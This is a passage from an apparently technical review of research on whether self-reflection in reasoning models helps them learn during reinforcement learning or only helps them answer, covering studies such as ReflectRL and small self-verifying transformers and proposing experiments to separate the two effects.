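They infer that reinforcement learning mainly improves the first attempt, not the quality of later reflection. The figures show where the extra accuracy came from, but reflection may have improved even though it adds nearly the same number of points. Suppose 70% of first answers are right before training and later text adds three points, repairing a net 10% of the wrong answers. After training, 77.7% of first answers are right and later text adds 3.1 points, repairing a net of about 14% of the wrong answers. The checks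 have become about 40% more effective at repairing errors, although the gain in points has hardly changed.

The comparison also can't show whether reflection helped the model during training, because both models could reflect throughout. Their first answers might have improved even without it.

### Reflective habits as preparation for reinforcement learning

Some researchers think a model needs reflective habits before reinforcement learning can do much for it. In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe 2025 work by Gandhi and others that names four such habits: verification, backtracking (abandoning an approach and returning to an earlier point), setting sub-goals, and reasoning backwards from the goal. The same reinforcement learning improved models that already showed these habits but did little for models that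 lacked them, a link the survey calls causal.

Comparing two models with different habits would be weak evidence on its own, because they usually differ in other ways too. Priming is a stronger test. Researchers take a model that lacks the habits, train one copy on examples that show them, and then put it and an unprimed copy through the same reinforcement learning.

The survey also covers a 2025 study by Cai and others on how much backtracking to include in the examples a model trains on before reinforcement learning. Longer traces with frequent backtracking made the reinforcement learning more stable, and harder problems with more possibilities to search needed examples with more backtracking. If this is right, the best amount of reflection to teach depends on the problem, and traces long enough for school problems would be too short for harder ones.

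Reflection could help a model learn by making it more likely that at least one attempt at a hard problem succeeds. If every attempt fails, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and its first answer is right 2% of the time. Without checks, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. If later checks correct another 3% of attempts, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The checks add only three percentage points to accuracy on such problems, but the model can learn from more than twice as many of them. Training on a successful attempt also reinforces the reasoning before its first answer. This might improve later first answers, although it also reinforces any mistake that a check corrected.

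This argument is about what could happen, and the survey reports no measurement of it. If it is right, it would explain how checks that rarely change an answer could still matter for training. It would also mean that rewards for shorter traces can do harm early in training if they remove checks before the model can solve the hard problems without them.

In a 2025 pilot study, *There May Not Be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Liu and others argued that self-reflection is often superficial and does not improve outcomes, according to summaries by Kang and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues. The "aha moment" is the point in reinforcement learning when a model supposedly learns, suddenly, to reflect. Hu and colleagues also describe studies that did find such a moment. In those studies, outputs became shorter in the first stage of training and longer in the second, when the "aha moment"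 occurred.

Two other papers support part of the sceptics' case, because they found reflection in models before any reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, tested 40 partly trained versions of the open model OLMo-2 on six sets of tasks. The researchers gave each version a worked solution with errors, added "Wait," and let it continue. The model reached the right answer at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations of version and task set when the errors came from another source, and in 154 when the errors were its own.

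One success in a set of dozens to thousands of problems is a very low threshold. The paper also counts any right answer as reflection, even if the model never mentions the error. The steady rise in accuracy with more pre-training, with an average correlation of 0.76, is more convincing.

*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it. On MATH-500, the original model reflected in 0.6% of cases. When the researchers gave it the reasoning model's trace up to the point where that model had written a word like "wait", it reflected in 18.6%. The reasoning model reflected almost every time. These rates measure how often a model started to reflect, not how often reflecting helped.

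If models already reflect before reinforcement learning, the training presumably makes them do it more often. That weakens the idea that they suddenly discover reflection during training, but it fits the view that models that already reflect benefit more from the training. The sceptics' other claim, that most reflection leaves the answer unchanged, could be true of a trained model even if reflection had helped it learn.

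### Small models that learn to check themselves

*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) separated reflection's effect on learning from its effect on answers more cleanly, using models small enough to train from scratch many times. The models had 1, 4 or 16 million parameters and did not use natural language. They learned to multiply whole numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles step by step. After each step, the model could write a tick or a cross, and a cross made it discard the step and try again.

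The researchers proved when such checks raise accuracy. Let μ be the chance that a proposed step is right, r the chance that the check rejects a right step, and a the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Because the model retries until a step passes, only the accepted steps count:

> chance that an accepted step is right = μ(1 − r) / ( μ(1 − r) + (1 − μ)a )

This is larger than μ exactly when r + a is less than 1. The table applies the formula to a ten-step problem with μ at 80%. The last column is the average number of steps in a successful solution, including rejected steps.

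| Check | r | a | Accepted step right | All ten steps right | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 80% | 11% | 10 |
| Weak but useful | 10% | 40% | 90% | 35% | 12.5 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 80% | 11% | 20 |
| Worse than a coin flip | 60% | 50% | 76% | 7% | 24 |

A check that misses 40% of the errors still triples the success rate here, because small gains at every step multiply. The verifier therefore doesn't need to be strong, but the result rests on the generous assumptions that the model has unlimited attempts and that each retry is as likely to succeed as the first. A reasoning model that re-reads its own solution may well repeat its mistake. When Yu and colleagues extend the proof to let the chance of success fall after each rejection, the condition on r becomes stricter. The proof also concerns checks on individual steps, most of which come before the first answer.

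Yu and colleagues trained one group of models only to solve problems, and another to solve the same problems from the same worked solutions and also label steps as right or wrong. They then switched the checks off and tested both groups on solving alone. In multiplication, learning simple labels (one tick or cross per step) greatly improved the models with 1 and 4 million parameters. These models could not correct anything during the test, so the improvement came entirely from training.

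The effect depended on the size of the model. Simple labels didn't help the largest model. Detailed labels, which mark each part of a step, didn't help the smallest model, but they did help the largest with numbers longer than those it had seen in training. Yu and colleagues suggest that learning to judge steps improves the model's internal representations, and Kang and colleagues suggest that re-checks show a student more solutions. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

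The comparison with reasoning models is limited because a reasoning model writes its own re-checks, which may be wrong. The small models were trained on ticks and crosses from a program that labeled each step correctly, so these labels gave them accurate information that the worked solutions lacked.

Turning on the checks during the test raised accuracy further on the harder problems for the models with 4 and 16 million parameters. It lowered accuracy in multiplication for the smallest model, which rejected too many correct steps. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy on familiar problem types but barely changed it on longer problems. The models rejected fewer correct steps but also accepted more wrong ones, so they had become more lenient rather than better at judging. Yu and colleagues explain that wrongly rejecting a step wastes some of the limited tokens available in training, while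 accepting everything is easy to learn.

They also found that reinforcement learning made reflection more frequent only when the model sampled its steps with more randomness. Retrying helps little if the model will propose the same step again, which may help explain why checking by repeating the work finds so few errors.

### Learning from another model's failed attempts

In *ReflectRL*, Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used reflection during training but not during testing. They collected 69,000 traces in which DeepSeek-R1 got a mathematics problem wrong. During reinforcement learning, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. In some attempts, it sees a failed trace in the prompt and is told to find the errors, repair the reasoning and solve the problem. In the others, it sees only the problem. The share of attempts with a failed trace shrinks during training, until the model always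 sees only the problem, as it does in the tests.

The approach depends on a "reflection advantage", meaning that on hard problems, the model succeeds more often when it repairs a good failed attempt than when it starts over. More groups of attempts then contain a success the model can learn from.

The table shows Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, with and without the failed traces.

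| Benchmark | GRPO | GRPO with ReflectRL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 22.2% | 25.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 10.5% | 12.8% |
| AMC | 54.3% | 58.7% |
| MATH-500 | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.5% | 43.0% |
| Minerva (science and mathematics) | 19.1% | 37.5% |
| ARC-c (school science) | 22.5% | 65.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 15.2% | 17.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.0% | 36.7% |

The paper reports average gains of 5.4 points on the first six sets, which test mathematics, and 19.1 on the last three. Without Minerva, the average gain in mathematics is 2.9 points. ARC-c accounts for three quarters of the 19.1-point average, and the comparison model scored lower there than random guessing among four options would. That model probably often failed to answer in the expected form, so much of the ARC-c gain may come from the trained model learning how to answer such questions. Bi and colleagues instead credit general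 reasoning skills. The gains on the competition sets are smaller but more believable, and a second training method produced similar ones.

Late in training, the trained model's responses averaged about 420 tokens, compared with more than 800 for GRPO alone. If the improvement comes from reflection, it comes from reflection during training, because at test time the model has no failed trace to repair and little room for long checks.

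Bi and colleagues also tried other failed traces. DeepSeek-R1's failures helped most, and the model's own failures helped only a little. Failures from a weaker model or from a different problem made the model less accurate than no trace at all. DeepSeek-R1's traces contained a longer stretch of correct reasoning before the first error, so part of the benefit must come from a strong model's partial solution. The error seems to matter as well, because the correct opening and the faulty part together helped more than either alone.

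The weak result with the model's own failures is the most relevant to verification passages, because a reasoning model that re-checks its answer is also working from its own attempt. ReflectRL is evidence that a model can learn from repairing a better model's mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it can learn from reviewing its own.

### Making a trained model reflect more

Another kind of experiment makes an existing model reflect more without training it. In *From Outcome to Representation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) amplified the internal components that most affect how often R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B uses words like "wait". On AIME 2024, the average number of such words per response rose from 113.9 to 156.5, and accuracy rose from 16.67% to 20.00%. They attribute the improvement to the increase in reflection.

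With 30 problems, the improvement is from five right answers to six. In the same paper, amplifying randomly chosen components raised another small model's AIME score from 10.00% to 16.67%, or from three right answers to five. We therefore can't tell from a one-problem change whether the extra reflection helped.

In a similar experiment, Zhu and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to reflection. They report that strengthening it raised accuracy by 12% in the best case, and that weakening it shortened outputs by more than 32% without a significant loss of accuracy. Both experiments change the model's behaviour but not its knowledge, so a gain would show that reflection helps a model answer but not whether it helps the model learn.

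### Separating the two kinds of help

An experiment that separates them has to vary reflection in training and in testing independently. Researchers could train copies of one model on the same problems with four kinds of example:

- **Short:** each trace ends at its first answer.
- **Re-checked:** the trace continues with the model's own checks.
- **Second solution:** the checks give way to an independent solution of the same length.
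- **Repeated:** the checks give way to a restatement of the first solution.

Each copy would then solve the same new problems, and the researchers would score both its first answer and its final answer.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| First answers, re-checked copy against short copy | help in learning |
| Final answers against first answers, within the re-checked copy | help in answering |
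| First answers, re-checked copy against the other two long copies | whether checking teaches more than variety or repetition does |

Kang and colleagues made the first two comparisons, on mostly confirmatory traces. Nobody in the work described here has made the third, which would test their explanation. That comparison would need harder problems with real corrections, and several training runs per copy because single runs in their second experiment differed by up to 1.7 points.

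Testing this in reinforcement learning needs a separate experiment. Two copies of the same model would train on the same problems, but the software would cut off one copy's traces at the first answer before scoring them, so later checks could never earn that copy a reward. If checks help the model answer but not learn, the two copies should end up with equally good first answers. If checks let a model learn from problems it would otherwise always fail, the copy that kept them should give better first answers, and its lead should be largest on problems the starting model almost never solved.
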